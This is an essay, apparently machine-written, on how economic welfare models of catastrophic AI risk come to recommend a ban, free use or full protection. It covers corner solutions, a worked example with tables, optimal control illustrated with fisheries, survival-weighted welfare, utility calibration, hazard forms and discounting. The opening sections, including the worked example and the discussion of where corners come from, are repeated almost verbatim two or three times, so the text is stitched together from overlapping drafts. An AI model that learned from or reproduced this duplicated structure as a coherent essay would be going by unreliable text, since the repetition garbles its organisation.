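# Optimal government policy toward catastrophic AI risk: when welfare models recommend a ban, free use or full protection

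## What does it mean for the best policy to lie at an extreme?

Economists who study catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence usually treat government policy as an optimisation problem. They imagine a social planner, a government that chooses policy to maximise the welfare of everyone it counts, and measure that welfare with a welfare function, a formula that combines consumption, survival and risk into a single number. AI raises this number by making people richer and perhaps healthier, but lowers it by adding to the chance of a catastrophe, which in most of these models means human extinction or a permanent loss of control over AI. The best policy is the permitted choice that makes the number largest.

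The best policy is often a compromise in which society uses AI up to the point where a little more would do as much harm as good. Economists call this an interior solution. In a corner solution, the best policy is at the edge of the allowed range, such as banning AI outright or leaving it entirely alone. Which one a model produces depends on how dangerous AI is, but also on the shape of the formulas. An economist who uses a straight line where a curve would be just as plausible can end up with a ban or unrestricted use almost regardless of the evidence about AI.

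### What the planner chooses

Most of the models concern how much AI society uses, L, or protection effort, A, which is the amount of resources that go into lowering AI risk, or both. In *Is artificial intelligence a hazardous technology?* (Herzog, 2024), L runs from zero, an embargo, towards infinity, which stands for no policy intervention, and A runs from zero to Ā, the most protection a global authority could agree on. Since chips and electricity limit AI use in practice, it is simpler to cap L at M, the amount people would use without restrictions. The extreme policies are then a ban (L = 0), free use (L = M), no protection (A = 0) and full protection (A = Ā).

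A planner who recommends free use has made a different calculation from private investors. Investors take wages and economy-wide risk as given because no single firm can move them, while the planner counts what happens when all firms move together. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) gives conditions under which a small coordinated cut in AI capacity raises human welfare, even though the market has settled at a level no investor wants to change. The planner therefore recommends free use only if it is still the best policy once these joint effects are counted.

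Policies can also be extreme in one respect and moderate in another. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, sets out four options that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has put forward for slowing down a leading AI company:

- a temporary pause on improving the most advanced models, with all computing power serving customers;
- minimum shares of computing power for customers and for safety research, 70 and 25 percent in the group's example;
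- a rule that the company's AI research may use only models that are nine months old;
- a cap on existential risk of 1 percent per company per month.

The pause sets capability research at zero and service to customers at its maximum, so it is at an extreme on both. The other three lie in between. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is much closer to a ban. It calls for worldwide limits on computing power and on research into better algorithms, on the grounds that nobody can reliably predict when a system will become dangerous.

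Some models allow only extreme policies. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) has a planner compare total welfare in a world with transformative AI and a world without it, with no option in between.

### A worked example

Suppose the benefit of using an amount L of AI is a·ln(1 + L). The first uses are worth the most and each further unit adds less. Suppose the harm is bL + kL²/2, where b is the harm from the very first unit and k is the speed at which the harm of further units grows. Welfare is the difference:

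W(L) = a·ln(1 + L) − bL − kL²/2, with 0 ≤ L ≤ M.

What matters is the slope of this curve, the gain or loss from a little more AI:

W′(L) = a/(1 + L) − b − kL.

The benefit term shrinks as L grows and the harm terms do not, so the slope can only fall. The signs of the slope at the two ends are therefore enough to tell whether the best policy lies at an extreme, and which one.

At L = 0 the slope is a − b, so a ban is best exactly when b ≥ a. If b ≥ a, more AI never helps, but if b < a, the first unit does more good than harm. The condition doesn't depend on k or M because it concerns only the first unit of AI.

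## What does it mean for the best policy to lie at an extreme?

Economists who study catastrophic risk from AI usually treat government policy as an optimisation problem. They imagine a social planner, a government that chooses policy to maximise the welfare of everyone it counts, and use a welfare function, a formula that combines consumption, survival and risk into a single number. AI raises this number by making people richer and perhaps healthier, but lowers it by increasing the chance of a catastrophe, which in most of these models means human extinction or a permanent loss of control over AI. The best policy is the permitted choice that makes the number largest.

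The best policy is often a compromise, in which society uses AI up to the point where a little more would do as much harm as good. Economists call this an interior solution. In other cases the best policy is at the edge of the allowed range, such as banning AI outright or leaving it entirely alone, which they call a corner solution. Which kind a model produces depends on how dangerous AI is and also on the shape of the model's formulas. An economist who assumes a straight-line relationship where a curve would be just as plausible can rule out every compromise before looking at any evidence about AI.

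### What the planner chooses

Most of the models concern how much AI society uses (L), protection effort (A), or both. Protection effort is the amount of resources that go into lowering AI risk. *Is artificial intelligence a hazardous technology?* (Herzog, 2024) lets L run from zero, an embargo, towards infinity, which means no policy intervention. A runs from zero to Ā, the most protection a global authority could agree on. Since chips and electricity limit AI use in practice, it is simpler to cap L at M, the amount people would use if nobody restricted them. The extreme policies are then a ban (L = 0), free use (L = M), no protection (A = 0) and full protection (A = Ā).

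A planner who recommends free use reaches that answer by a different calculation from the one private investors make. Private investors take wages and economy-wide risk as given because no single firm can change them, while the planner counts the effects of all firms acting together. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) gives conditions under which a small coordinated cut in AI capacity raises human welfare, even though the market has settled at a level no investor wants to change. The planner recommends free use only if it is still the best policy once these wider effects are counted.

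Policies can also be extreme in one respect and moderate in another. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, sets out four options that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, lists for slowing down a leading AI company:

- a temporary pause on improving the most advanced models, with all computing power serving customers;
- minimum shares of computing power for customers and for safety research, 70 and 25 percent in the group's example;
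- a lag on the models the company uses for its own AI research, nine months in the example;
- a cap on existential risk, 1 percent per company per month in the example.

The pause combines two opposite extremes, with capability research at zero and service to customers at its maximum. The other three lie in between. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is much closer to a ban. It calls for globally enforced limits on both computing power and research into better algorithms, on the grounds that nobody can reliably predict when AI systems will become dangerous.

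Some models allow only extreme policies. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a planner compares total welfare in a world with transformative AI and a world without it. Because these are the only two options, the planner must choose one extreme or the other.

### A worked example

Suppose the benefit of using an amount L of AI is a·ln(1 + L). The first uses are worth the most and each further unit adds less. Suppose the harm is bL + kL²/2, where b is the harm per unit at the very start and k is the speed at which the harm of further units grows. Welfare is the difference:

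W(L) = a·ln(1 + L) − bL − kL²/2, with 0 ≤ L ≤ M.

What matters is the slope of this curve, the gain or loss from a little more AI:

W′(L) = a/(1 + L) − b − kL.

As L grows, the benefit term shrinks while the harm terms stay level or grow, so the slope falls. Its signs at the two ends therefore determine whether the best policy lies at an extreme.

A ban is best exactly when b ≥ a. In that case, more AI never helps. If b is smaller than a, the slope at L = 0, which is a − b, is positive, so the first bit of AI does more good than harm. The condition for a ban doesn't depend on k or M, so in this model, how badly things would go at high levels of use doesn't affect whether to ban AI.

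At the other end, free use is best when the marginal benefit at the maximum still covers the marginal harm, a/(1 + M) ≥ b + kM. In every remaining case the slope starts positive, ends negative and crosses zero once, where (b + kL)(1 + L) = a. Some numbers, with a = 10 and M = 4:

| b | k | Slope at L = 0 | Slope at L = 4 | Best L | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | −2 | −14 | 0 | ban |
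| 4 | 1 | +6 | −6 | 1 | limited use |
| 0 | 50 | +10 | −198 | 0.17 | very limited use |
| 1 | 0.1 | +9 | +0.6 | 4 | free use |

When b = 0, harm grows with the square of L, so its slope starts at zero and a tiny amount of AI brings a benefit while doing almost no damage. Raising k from 1 to 50 pushes the best level of AI down towards zero, but no value of k gets it all the way there. An economist who writes harm as kL²/2 has therefore ruled out a ban by choosing that formula. The benefit formula can also rule out a ban: if the benefit were √L, its slope would be infinite at L = 0, and a ban would not be optimal for any value of b.

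Supporters of a ban can answer that harm need not increase gradually from zero. The case for the superintelligence agreement rests on the claim that any actor building such a system, anywhere, would threaten everyone, so harm would jump as soon as L rose above zero. With a = 10, b = 0 and k = 1, welfare without this jump reaches its maximum of 9.44 when use is 2.70. If having any AI at all adds a fixed harm larger than 9.44, a ban is again the best policy.

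### Where corners come from

The most common reason for a corner, and the easiest to defend, is that welfare keeps rising or keeps falling all the way to the edge, as in the first and last rows of the table. This happens when AI is so harmful, or so useful, that no intermediate policy balances the harm against the benefit. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023) gives an example in which AI brings rapid growth and a 2 percent yearly chance of extinction. In that example it is best not to run the AI at all, because the expected loss outweighs the gain from the start.

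An extreme result is more suspect when it comes from a model's linearity. Without curvature, welfare in the worked example is just (a − b)L, so the best policy is as much AI as possible when a exceeds b and none when a is less than b. If the two are equal, every level is equally good. A tiny increase in a, from just below b to just above it, moves the best policy from a ban to free use, whereas in the curved version it would move the best L only slightly. Protection effort enters Herzog's equations linearly, and the best effort is either none or the maximum.

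The best policy also lies at an extreme when welfare first falls and then rises as AI use grows. Suppose the benefit is 2L and the harm is 6√L, so that the first systems do the most damage and later ones add less and less. Marginal benefit equals marginal harm at L = 2.25, but welfare there is −4.5, the lowest point on the curve, so a planner who chose that level would be choosing the worst policy. Welfare returns to zero only at L = 9. If the maximum M is 4, free use gives −4 and the planner should ban AI. If M is 16, free use gives +8 and the planner should allow everything.

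Numerical optimization can also mistake a local optimum, which is better than nearby options, for the best option overall. Houlden (2024), in an extension of *The AI Dilemma* on the Effective Altruism Forum, calculated how long society should pause before deploying risky AI. A correction added in August 2025 explained that the code had found a local optimum instead of the global one. The corrected code finds that a pause is optimal in some cases. A reliable safeguard is to compare welfare at both extremes and at every point between them where marginal gains and losses balance.

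The remaining source of extreme recommendations is infinite value. If extra consumption keeps adding to wellbeing without limit, and AI might deliver unlimited consumption, then expected welfare is infinite even when the chance of success is 1 percent. Jones shows that a planner with such preferences should accept any extinction risk short of certainty, and calls the result "unappealing". Infinite value can also lead to the opposite recommendation. With a ceiling on wellbeing and no gain in life expectancy from AI, Jones finds that the tolerable risk falls to zero as the planner stops discounting the future, because an endless future is then at stake. I would not put much trust in either recommendation, since no amount of evidence about AI could change it.

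## What does it mean for the best policy to lie at an extreme?

Economists who study catastrophic risk from AI usually treat government policy as an optimisation problem. They imagine a social planner, a government that chooses policy to maximise the welfare of everyone it counts. They measure welfare with a welfare function, a formula that combines consumption, survival and risk into a single number. AI raises welfare by making people richer and perhaps healthier, and lowers it by adding to the chance of a catastrophe, which in most of these models means human extinction or a permanent loss of control over AI. The best policy is the permitted choice that gives the highest welfare.

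The best policy is often a compromise in which society uses AI up to the point where a little more would do as much harm as good. Economists call this an interior solution. In other cases the best policy is at the edge of the allowed range, such as banning AI outright or leaving it entirely alone, which they call a corner solution. Which of the two is best in a model depends on how dangerous AI is, but also on the shape of the formulas. An economist who assumes a straight line where a curve would be just as plausible can rule out every compromise before looking at any evidence about AI.

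### What the planner chooses

Most of the models concern society's AI use (L), protection effort (A), or both. Protection effort is the amount of resources devoted to lowering AI risk. In *Is artificial intelligence a hazardous technology?*, Herzog (2024) lets L range from zero (an embargo) towards infinity (no policy intervention), and A from zero to Ā, the most protection a global authority could agree on. Since chips and electricity limit AI use in practice, it is simpler to give L a maximum, M, the amount people would use without restrictions. The extreme policies are then a ban (L = 0), free use (L = M), no protection (A = 0) and full protection (A = Ā).

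Free use is the planner's best policy only if it maximizes welfare after counting effects that private investors ignore. Investors take wages and economy-wide risk as given because no single firm can move them, whereas the planner counts what happens when all firms act together. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) gives conditions under which a small coordinated cut in AI capacity raises human welfare, even though the market has settled at a level no investor wants to change.

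Policies can also be extreme in one respect and moderate in another. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, sets out four options that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, lists for slowing down a leading AI company:

- a temporary pause on improving the most advanced models, with all computing power serving customers;
- minimum shares of computing power for customers and for safety research, 70 and 25 percent in the group's example;
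- a lag on the models the company uses for its own AI research, nine months in the example;
- a cap on existential risk, 1 percent per company per month in the example.

The pause sets capability research to zero and service to customers to its maximum, so it lies at opposite extremes for the two activities. The other three lie somewhere in between. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a policy much closer to a ban, with globally enforced limits on both computing power and research into better algorithms, on the grounds that nobody can reliably predict when AI systems will become dangerous.

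Some models can only recommend an extreme because they include only two options. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), for example, has a planner compare total welfare in a world with transformative AI and a world without it.

### A worked example

Suppose the benefit of using an amount L of AI is a·ln(1 + L). The first uses are worth the most and each further unit adds less. Suppose the harm is bL + kL²/2, where b is the harm per unit at the very start and k is the speed at which the harm of further units grows. Welfare is the difference:

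W(L) = a·ln(1 + L) − bL − kL²/2, with 0 ≤ L ≤ M.

What matters is the slope of this curve, the gain or loss from a little more AI:

W′(L) = a/(1 + L) − b − kL.

As L grows, the benefit term shrinks while the harm terms stay level or grow, so the slope falls. Its signs at the two ends therefore determine whether the best policy lies at an extreme.

At L = 0 the slope is a − b. If b ≥ a, more AI never helps and the planner should ban it. If b < a, the first bit of AI does more good than harm, so a ban cannot be best. The condition for a ban doesn't include k or M, so in this model, how badly things would go at high levels of use doesn't affect whether to ban.

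At the other end, free use is best when the marginal benefit at the maximum still covers the marginal harm, a/(1 + M) ≥ b + kM. In every remaining case the slope starts positive, ends negative and crosses zero once, where (b + kL)(1 + L) = a. Some numbers, with a = 10 and M = 4:

| b | k | Slope at L = 0 | Slope at L = 4 | Best L | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | −2 | −14 | 0 | ban |
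| 4 | 1 | +6 | −6 | 1 | limited use |
| 0 | 50 | +10 | −198 | 0.17 | very limited use |
| 1 | 0.1 | +9 | +0.6 | 4 | free use |

When b = 0, harm grows with the square of L, so its slope is zero at L = 0. A tiny amount of AI then does almost no damage and still brings a benefit. Raising k pushes the best level towards zero, but no value of k makes it zero. An economist who writes harm as kL²/2 has therefore ruled out a ban by choosing that formula. The choice of benefit formula can also rule out a ban. If the benefit were √L, its slope would be infinite at L = 0, so a ban would never be best, whatever the value of b.

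Supporters of a ban can answer that harm need not start small. The case for the superintelligence agreement rests on the claim that any actor building such a system, anywhere, would threaten everyone, so harm would jump as soon as L rises above zero. The model can include this jump as a fixed harm from having any AI at all. With a = 10, b = 0 and k = 1, the best level of use is 2.70 and welfare there is 9.44, so a fixed harm larger than 9.44 would make the ban the best policy again.

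### Where corners come from

The most common reason for the best policy to lie at an extreme is that welfare only rises, or only falls, across the whole range of policies, as in the ban and free-use rows of the table. This case is also the easiest to defend. It means that AI is so harmful, or so useful, that the trade-off never balances. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023) gives an example in which AI brings rapid growth and a 2 percent yearly chance of extinction. The best length of time to run it is zero, because the expected loss outweighs the gain from the start.

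Extreme answers are more suspect when they come from linearity in the model. If the worked example had no curvature, welfare would be (a − b)L, and the planner would choose as much AI as possible when a exceeds b and none when a is less than b. If the two were equal, every level would be equally good. Raising a from just below b to just above it would move the best policy from a ban to free use, whereas in the curved version it would move the best L only slightly. Protection effort enters Herzog's equations linearly, and its best level is all or nothing.

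Other welfare curves fall before they rise. Suppose the benefit is 2L and the harm is 6√L, so that the first systems do most of the damage and later ones add less and less. Marginal benefit equals marginal harm at L = 2.25, but welfare there is −4.5, the lowest point on the curve, so a planner who chose that level would be choosing the worst policy available. Welfare returns to zero only at L = 9. If the maximum M is 4, free use gives −4 and the planner should ban AI. If M is 16, free use gives +8 and the planner should allow everything.

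Numerical code can produce a similar error. Houlden (2024), in an extension of *The AI Dilemma* on the Effective Altruism Forum, calculated how long society should pause before deploying risky AI. A correction added in August 2025 explained that the code had found a local optimum, the best point among those nearby, rather than the global one. The corrected code finds that a pause is optimal in some cases. Comparing welfare at both extremes and at every balancing point reliably prevents this error.

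The remaining source of extreme policies is infinite welfare. If extra consumption keeps adding to wellbeing without limit, and AI might deliver unlimited consumption, then expected welfare is infinite even when the chance of success is 1 percent. Jones shows that a planner with such preferences should accept any extinction risk short of certainty, and calls the result "unappealing". Infinity can also lead to the opposite extreme. If wellbeing has a ceiling and AI doesn't increase life expectancy, Jones finds that the tolerable risk falls to zero as the planner stops discounting the future, because an endless future is then at stake. In both cases, evidence about AI doesn't affect the recommended policy, even if it halves the estimated danger.

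### Choosing a whole path

In the worked example the planner picks one number, once. Risk builds up over years, though, and what a government allows today changes the position it faces tomorrow. Optimal control is the mathematics of choosing a whole path of actions. The Soviet mathematician Lev Pontryagin laid out its central result, the maximum principle, around 1950. Schrimpf and Kasahara (2020), in *Optimal Control*, list among the problems that drove the field how to launch a satellite on the least fuel and how to land a spaceship softly on the moon. For a planner who adds up a flow of welfare, u, from now until a final date T, the recipe goes like this:

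1. Pick out the state, x. This is a stock that the planner inherits and cannot change at a stroke, such as the fish in a lake or the risk that has accumulated so far. Write down how fast it changes, dx/dt = f.
2. Pick out the control, which the planner can reset at every moment, and its limits. For AI use that is L, between 0 and M.
3. Form the Hamiltonian, H = u + λf. It adds the welfare flowing in right now to the value of what today's choice does to the stock.
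4. Work out λ, the shadow price, which is what one more unit of the stock adds to total welfare from now on. It follows the rule −dλ/dt = ∂H/∂x, and for a harmful stock it is negative.
5. Fix the end condition. If the planner may leave any amount of stock behind and nothing after T counts, then λ(T) = 0.
6. At every moment, choose the control that makes H as large as possible.

The shadow price of a stock is the value of having one more unit of it. *The intuition behind optimal control as explained by Dorfman (1969)* (2024), a set of lecture notes, illustrates this with a stock whose every unit yields a steady benefit. If that benefit is one a year, an extra unit is worth ten with ten years left, one with a year left and nothing at the end. Its value falls at the same rate as it yields benefits.

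The best policy can lie at an extreme because of step 6, which chooses the L that makes H largest. Students tend to set the slope of H to zero instead, but *A quick introduction to Optimal Control* (2024) warns that the two are not equivalent, since H may be largest at a limit of L. This is nearly always the case when H is linear in L. H then has the form ψ + σL, where ψ collects the terms that do not involve L, and σ, the switching function, is the immediate gain from one more unit of L plus its effect on the stock, valued at λ. The planner sets L at its maximum if σ is positive and at zero if σ is negative, which mathematicians call a "bang-bang" policy. If σ stays at zero for a while, H does not depend on L, and the planner has to find L indirectly, from the condition that σ remains zero.

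### Fish

Roughan (2016), in *Variational Methods & Optimal Control*, applies the recipe to a fishery. The stock x grows at rate g, the fleet catches h a year, with h between 0 and 1, and the planner wants the largest total catch by date T, discounting later fish at rate ρ. The Hamiltonian is

H = h·e^(−ρt) + λ(gx − h),

so the switching function is σ = e^(−ρt) − λ. The rule for the shadow price gives λ = λ₀·e^(−gt), and the end condition λ(T) = 0 forces λ₀ to be zero. An extra fish in the water is worth nothing at any date. That leaves σ = e^(−ρt), which is always positive, and the planner fishes at the maximum rate from start to finish, even if the stock dies out.

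The result looks absurd because nothing in the problem stops the stock from going below zero, so the fleet can keep catching fish that no longer exist. Requiring that the stock never go negative lets the last fish have a positive value, and the answer from the same method then depends on how fast the fish multiply. Start with a stock of 1 and a horizon of 20 years. If fish multiply at 10 percent a year and the discount rate is 5 percent, the planner should leave the lake alone for about fourteen and a half years and then fish at full capacity until the stock is gone at the final date. If fish multiply at only 2 percent, the planner should fish at full capacity immediately, and the lake is empty in about a year. In both cases the planner fishes either at full capacity or not at all, and which comes first depends on whether the fish's growth rate is above or below the discount rate.

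In a more realistic fishery, growth slows as the water becomes crowded, and catches depend on how many fish are there. Clark, Clarke and Munro (1979), in *The Optimal Exploitation of Renewable Resource Stocks*, show that such a fishery has one best stock. The fleet should fish at maximum effort when the stock is above that level, stop fishing when it is below, and catch exactly the yearly growth once the stock reaches it. For a stock already depleted by unrestricted fishing, they accept the "drastic" implication of closing the fishery until the fish recover. If closure is politically impossible, the fleet should fish at the lowest feasible effort. When fishing costs nothing, the best stock is the one at which the extra yearly growth from one more fish equals the discount rate. With growth of 0.4x(1 − x) a year and a 5 percent discount rate, that is about 44 percent of the unfished level.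 The best policy here uses extreme measures to reach a moderate stock, and closure is the fastest way for a depleted fishery to get there.

Woodward (2024), in *Optimal control with constraints and MRAP problems*, a lecture on policies that approach a target as fast as possible, gives an example with no such target. A saver owns an asset that yields a return r each year, can reinvest the income or consume it, and values every unit of consumption equally. The best policy is to reinvest all the income until 1/r years before the end and consume all of it after that. With a return of 5 percent and a horizon of 50 years, the saver consumes nothing for 30 years and then spends all the income for 20. A longer horizon delays the start of consumption by the same number of years, and with no final date the saver never consumes anything. Woodward advises care with linear models because they often lead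 to corner solutions that make little economic sense.

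## How do the models weigh AI's benefits against a catastrophe?

If a model subtracts harm from benefit, as in the formula a·ln(1 + L) − bL − kL²/2, a large enough benefit can outweigh a catastrophe. Most economists who write about extinction instead multiply the value of the future by the probability that people survive to enjoy it. The two methods can lead to different policies even when everyone agrees on the danger and the benefits.

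### Subtraction and multiplication

Herzog uses the first method in a general form, W(U(L), P(L)), where U is the benefit of AI use and P is the disutility of its risks. Welfare rises with U and falls with P. Herzog sets the cross-derivative to zero, so the harm from a little more risk doesn't depend on the size of the benefits. Herzog links P to a probability of survival, δe^(−δL), but this equals δ rather than 1 when there is no AI, and the model never multiplies U by it.

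With the second method, expected welfare is S·V, where S is the probability of survival and V is the value of the future if people survive. Extinction counts as zero. Suppose the future is worth 100 without AI and 150 with AI that works, and that AI kills everyone with probability p. Multiplying gives 150(1 − p), which breaks even with having no AI at a risk of one in three. Subtracting the expected loss of the no-AI future instead gives 150 − 100p, which breaks even at one in two. Subtraction tolerates too much risk because extinction would also destroy the gains from AI, and a harm term with a zero cross-derivative doesn't grow with those gains.

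Raising the harm to 150p would fix this case, but subtraction still fails when one risk follows another. Two successive 60 percent risks would subtract 90 each and leave −30, which is worse than extinction. Multiplying by the 16 percent chance of surviving both risks gives a value of 24.

The biggest difference concerns irreversibility. In the extended version of Herzog's model, P is a stock:

dP/dt = αL − βA − κP.

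AI use adds to the disutility, protection effort reduces it, and a share κ of it fades each year. If κ is 10 percent and society stops using AI, the disutility halves in about seven years. Survival S follows dS/dt = −δS, so it can only fall. A government can lower the hazard δ to slow further losses, but it can't reverse past deaths.

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) treats survival as a stock, S, whose shadow price is the expected value of civilisation from now on. S multiplies both the cost and the benefit of a safety measure, so it cancels out of the condition for the best policy. A society that has come through a dangerous century should therefore choose as it would have if that century had been safe. In Herzog's model, by contrast, a dangerous past can leave behind a high P that people go on suffering from.

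Multiplication also has a weakness, because it treats every catastrophe as a total loss. *The Economics of p(doom)* counts permanent human disempowerment as doom, but the welfare formula assigns survivors a value of zero, as if they had died. A more general formula is (1 − p)·V_good + p·V_bad. If life under a hostile AI were worth 30 in the example, the break-even risk would rise from 33 to 42 percent. If it were worth −50, worse than death, the break-even risk would fall to 25 percent. For harms that society can repair, such as a cyberattack, subtraction is more natural.

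### What a year of life is worth

Multiplying by survival only works if the formula puts a number on being alive. Most of these models use constant-relative-risk-aversion (CRRA) utility, named for the fact that people respond to a gamble over a given percentage of their consumption in the same way whether they are rich or poor:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1 − γ) if γ is not 1, and u(c) = ū + ln c if γ = 1.

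If c is consumption per person and γ is risk aversion, an extra dollar is worth c^(−γ). Doubling someone's consumption therefore cuts the value of their next dollar to a half if γ is 1, a quarter if γ is 2 and an eighth if γ is 3.

The constant ū makes life worth more than death, which has a utility of zero. Without it, utility for γ = 2 would be −1/c, which is negative at every level of consumption, so the planner would prefer extinction.

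To find ū, Jones uses the value of a year of life, v(c) = u(c)/(u′(c)·c). Dividing by u′(c) converts utility into consumption, and dividing by c expresses it in years of consumption. In the United States, the value of a statistical life, the amount people will pay to prevent one expected death, is about $10 million. For a 40-year-old with 40 years left, that is $250,000 per year of life. Consumption per person is about $40,000, so v is 6.25, which Jones rounds to 6. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate of about 5 for the United States in 2019.

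A value of 6 is a rate for small risks and doesn't mean that anyone could pay six years' consumption for one more year of life. Someone with a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing a year of life would give up 0.6 percent of a year's consumption, or $240, to remove the risk.

With CRRA utility, v(c) = ū·c^(γ−1) − 1/(γ − 1), or ū + ln c if γ = 1. Setting today's consumption to 1 and v to 6 then gives ū for each γ. The rest of this table follows from the utility formula:

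| γ | ū | Utility today | Utility at 2 times today's consumption | Utility at 10 times | Ceiling | Consumption at which utility is zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 6.69 | 8.30 | none | $99 |
| 2 | 7 | 6 | 6.50 | 6.90 | 7 | $5,700 |
| 3 | 6.5 | 6 | 6.375 | 6.495 | 6.5 | $11,100 |

When γ is above 1, the consumption term is negative and shrinks towards zero as people get richer, so utility rises towards ū but never exceeds it. With γ = 2, even infinite consumption would make a year of life only one-sixth better than it is for the average American today. This ceiling is the main reason some planners refuse even small gambles on extinction that others would accept.

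The last column shows a weakness of the calibration. With γ = 2, the formula implies that a person who consumes less than $5,700 a year would be better off dead, yet a large share of humanity lives on less and wants to go on living. The formula fits the average American but shouldn't be applied to the world's poor. Trammell and Aschenbrenner avoid the constant ū by measuring consumption in units of the level at which life is only as good as death. This produces the same curve with a ceiling of 1/(γ − 1), but somebody still has to choose that level.

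Income also affects how people should weigh AI's benefits against the risk of extinction. With γ = 2, v is 7c − 1, which is 13 for someone who consumes $80,000 and 2.5 for someone who consumes $20,000. The richer person therefore has much more to lose from extinction relative to what growth can offer.

It is also unclear whether γ belongs in the formula. Economists estimate it from individual behaviour, such as how people spread their spending over time. *The Economics of p(doom)* warns that the same number may not describe humanity's willingness to risk extinction. It also notes that a few political leaders or heads of AI companies may make the decision, and they may be much less cautious than the average person.

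### What form the risk takes

The simplest way to model the risk is with a constant hazard δ per period, which makes the chance of surviving T periods e^(−δT). If the hazard is 1 percent a month, the probability of extinction within a year is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent. Within twelve years it is 76 percent. If the hazard never falls, extinction is eventually certain, and the average wait is 1/δ, here 100 months.

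Jones's second model, by contrast, treats AI as a one-off gamble. Everyone dies with probability δ when society adopts AI, and if they survive, they face no further danger from it. But an AI system could behave well at first and become dangerous later, so *The Economics of p(doom)* allows extinction at any time after an AI takeover.

The hazard may also rise as AI makes people richer. *The Economics of p(doom)* considers three ways this could happen. In the first, the hazard is proportional to a power of consumption. In the second, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to the hazard. In the third, the hazard levels off at a maximum. If consumption keeps growing, extinction is eventually certain in all three, but it comes much sooner in the first.

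In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, the hazard rises with the level of technology and falls when society gives up consumption for safety. With the parameters of their simulation, doubling technology doubles the hazard, and halving the share of output that people consume cuts the hazard to a quarter. If technology doubles and society keeps consumption constant, spending the extra output on safety, the hazard therefore halves. Long-run survival is possible only if the hazard falls towards zero quickly enough. A hazard that starts at 1 percent a year and shrinks by 5 percent a year adds up to 0.2 over all time, which leaves an 82 percent chance of never going extinct.

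Herzog's stock of risk, P, lowers welfare directly rather than acting as a hazard. Letting P determine δ would combine the two approaches. Danger would then fade after society stopped using AI, as in Herzog's model, but any loss of survival probability along the way would be permanent.

Most of these models leave out what AI developers are doing at any given moment. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, separates the danger of having a powerful model, which accrues per month, from the danger of training a stronger one, which accrues per step of capability. The hazard is

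δ = [h(F) + q(F)·dF/dt]·e^(−K),

where F is the capability of the best model and K is the stock of safety knowledge. The term h(F) is the risk per month, or state hazard, and q(F) is the risk per step, or step hazard.

In Gan's scenario, a company developing AI at full speed takes 18 months to go from systems that automate machine-learning engineering to systems that surpass human scientists in every field. The chance of a catastrophe on the way is 75 percent, a cumulative hazard of 1.39, with state hazard and step hazard each contributing half. If the company took twice as long and learned nothing more about safety, the state hazard would double and the step hazard would stay the same, raising the total to 2.08 and the chance of catastrophe to 87.5 percent.

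Safety knowledge can reverse this. In the same scenario, a year of safety research before development begins multiplies every later hazard by 0.36 and lowers the chance of catastrophe to about 40 percent. Gan chose the productivity of safety research to match the AI Futures Project's judgement that strict regulation would have about this effect, so the result is not evidence that a pause would work this well.

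The type of risk also determines whether a ban is safe. Stopping development ends the danger if it all comes from taking new steps, but leaves society exposed indefinitely if dangerous systems already exist. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in the revised *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that in the second case technological development can lower total risk by bringing solutions sooner and making society rich enough to pay for safety.

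### Discounting and future people

A planner who discounts at rate ρ gives a benefit t years away a weight of e^(−ρt). If N people enjoy a constant utility u and the hazard is δ, total expected welfare is N·u/(ρ + δ). An extinction risk therefore has the same effect on the total as a higher discount rate. The discount rate in turn determines how much a hazard of 1 percent a year costs:

| Discount rate | Years' worth of utility with no hazard | With a 1% yearly hazard | Share lost |
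|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 16.7 | 17% |
| 1% | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 91 | 91% |

The discount rate doesn't always matter. In Jones's simplest model all the growth and all the risk come immediately, so N/ρ multiplies both the lives at stake and the extra consumption and cancels out.

Where the discount rate ρ does matter, its right value is mostly an ethical question. Part of ρ can stand for natural extinction risks such as asteroids, but Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that these are below one in 870,000 a year. Nearly all of a 1 or 2 percent rate is therefore a judgement about how much later lives should count. *The Economics of p(doom)* uses rates from 0.2 to 5 percent.

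Population growth matters in a similar way. A planner who adds up everyone's utility subtracts the population growth rate n from the discount rate ρ, because each later year has more people, while a planner who cares about average utility uses ρ alone. With a discount rate of 2 percent and population growth of 1 percent, the first planner values the future at 100 years' worth of today's utility and the second at 50.

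*The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) examines how people should discount the future if death and extinction were their only reasons for doing so. It finds that a purely selfish person adds the two risks together, since either would end that person's life. A planner who looks after a population of constant size counts only extinction risk, because births make up for individual deaths but not for extinction. If mortality is 1 percent a year and extinction risk is 0.1 percent, the selfish person discounts at about 1.1 percent and the planner at 0.1 percent, so the planner values the future about eleven times as much.

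The paradox in the title is that people who learn of a higher extinction risk become more impatient, and therefore less willing to invest in preventing extinction. This applies to danger they can't remove. If the unavoidable hazard is 10 percent a year, preventing a separate disaster today gives humanity only ten more years on average. Growiec and Prettner make an exception for measures that people believe will lower the risk for years to come, which is what most AI policies aim to do.

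Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that counting future people at full weight "overshoots", since it would justify extreme sacrifices by the present generation for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would reject such sacrifices. They think the interests of people alive today already justify much more protection than governments now provide. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, reaches a similar conclusion without placing any value on future generations.

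### Is a risk to everyone worse than the same risk to each person?

Jones's planner treats the certain death of 10 percent of people the same as a 10 percent chance that everyone dies, because each person has a 10 percent chance of dying either way. Jones acknowledges that many people think risking everyone's death is worse, and that a planner who agreed would take fewer risks with AI.
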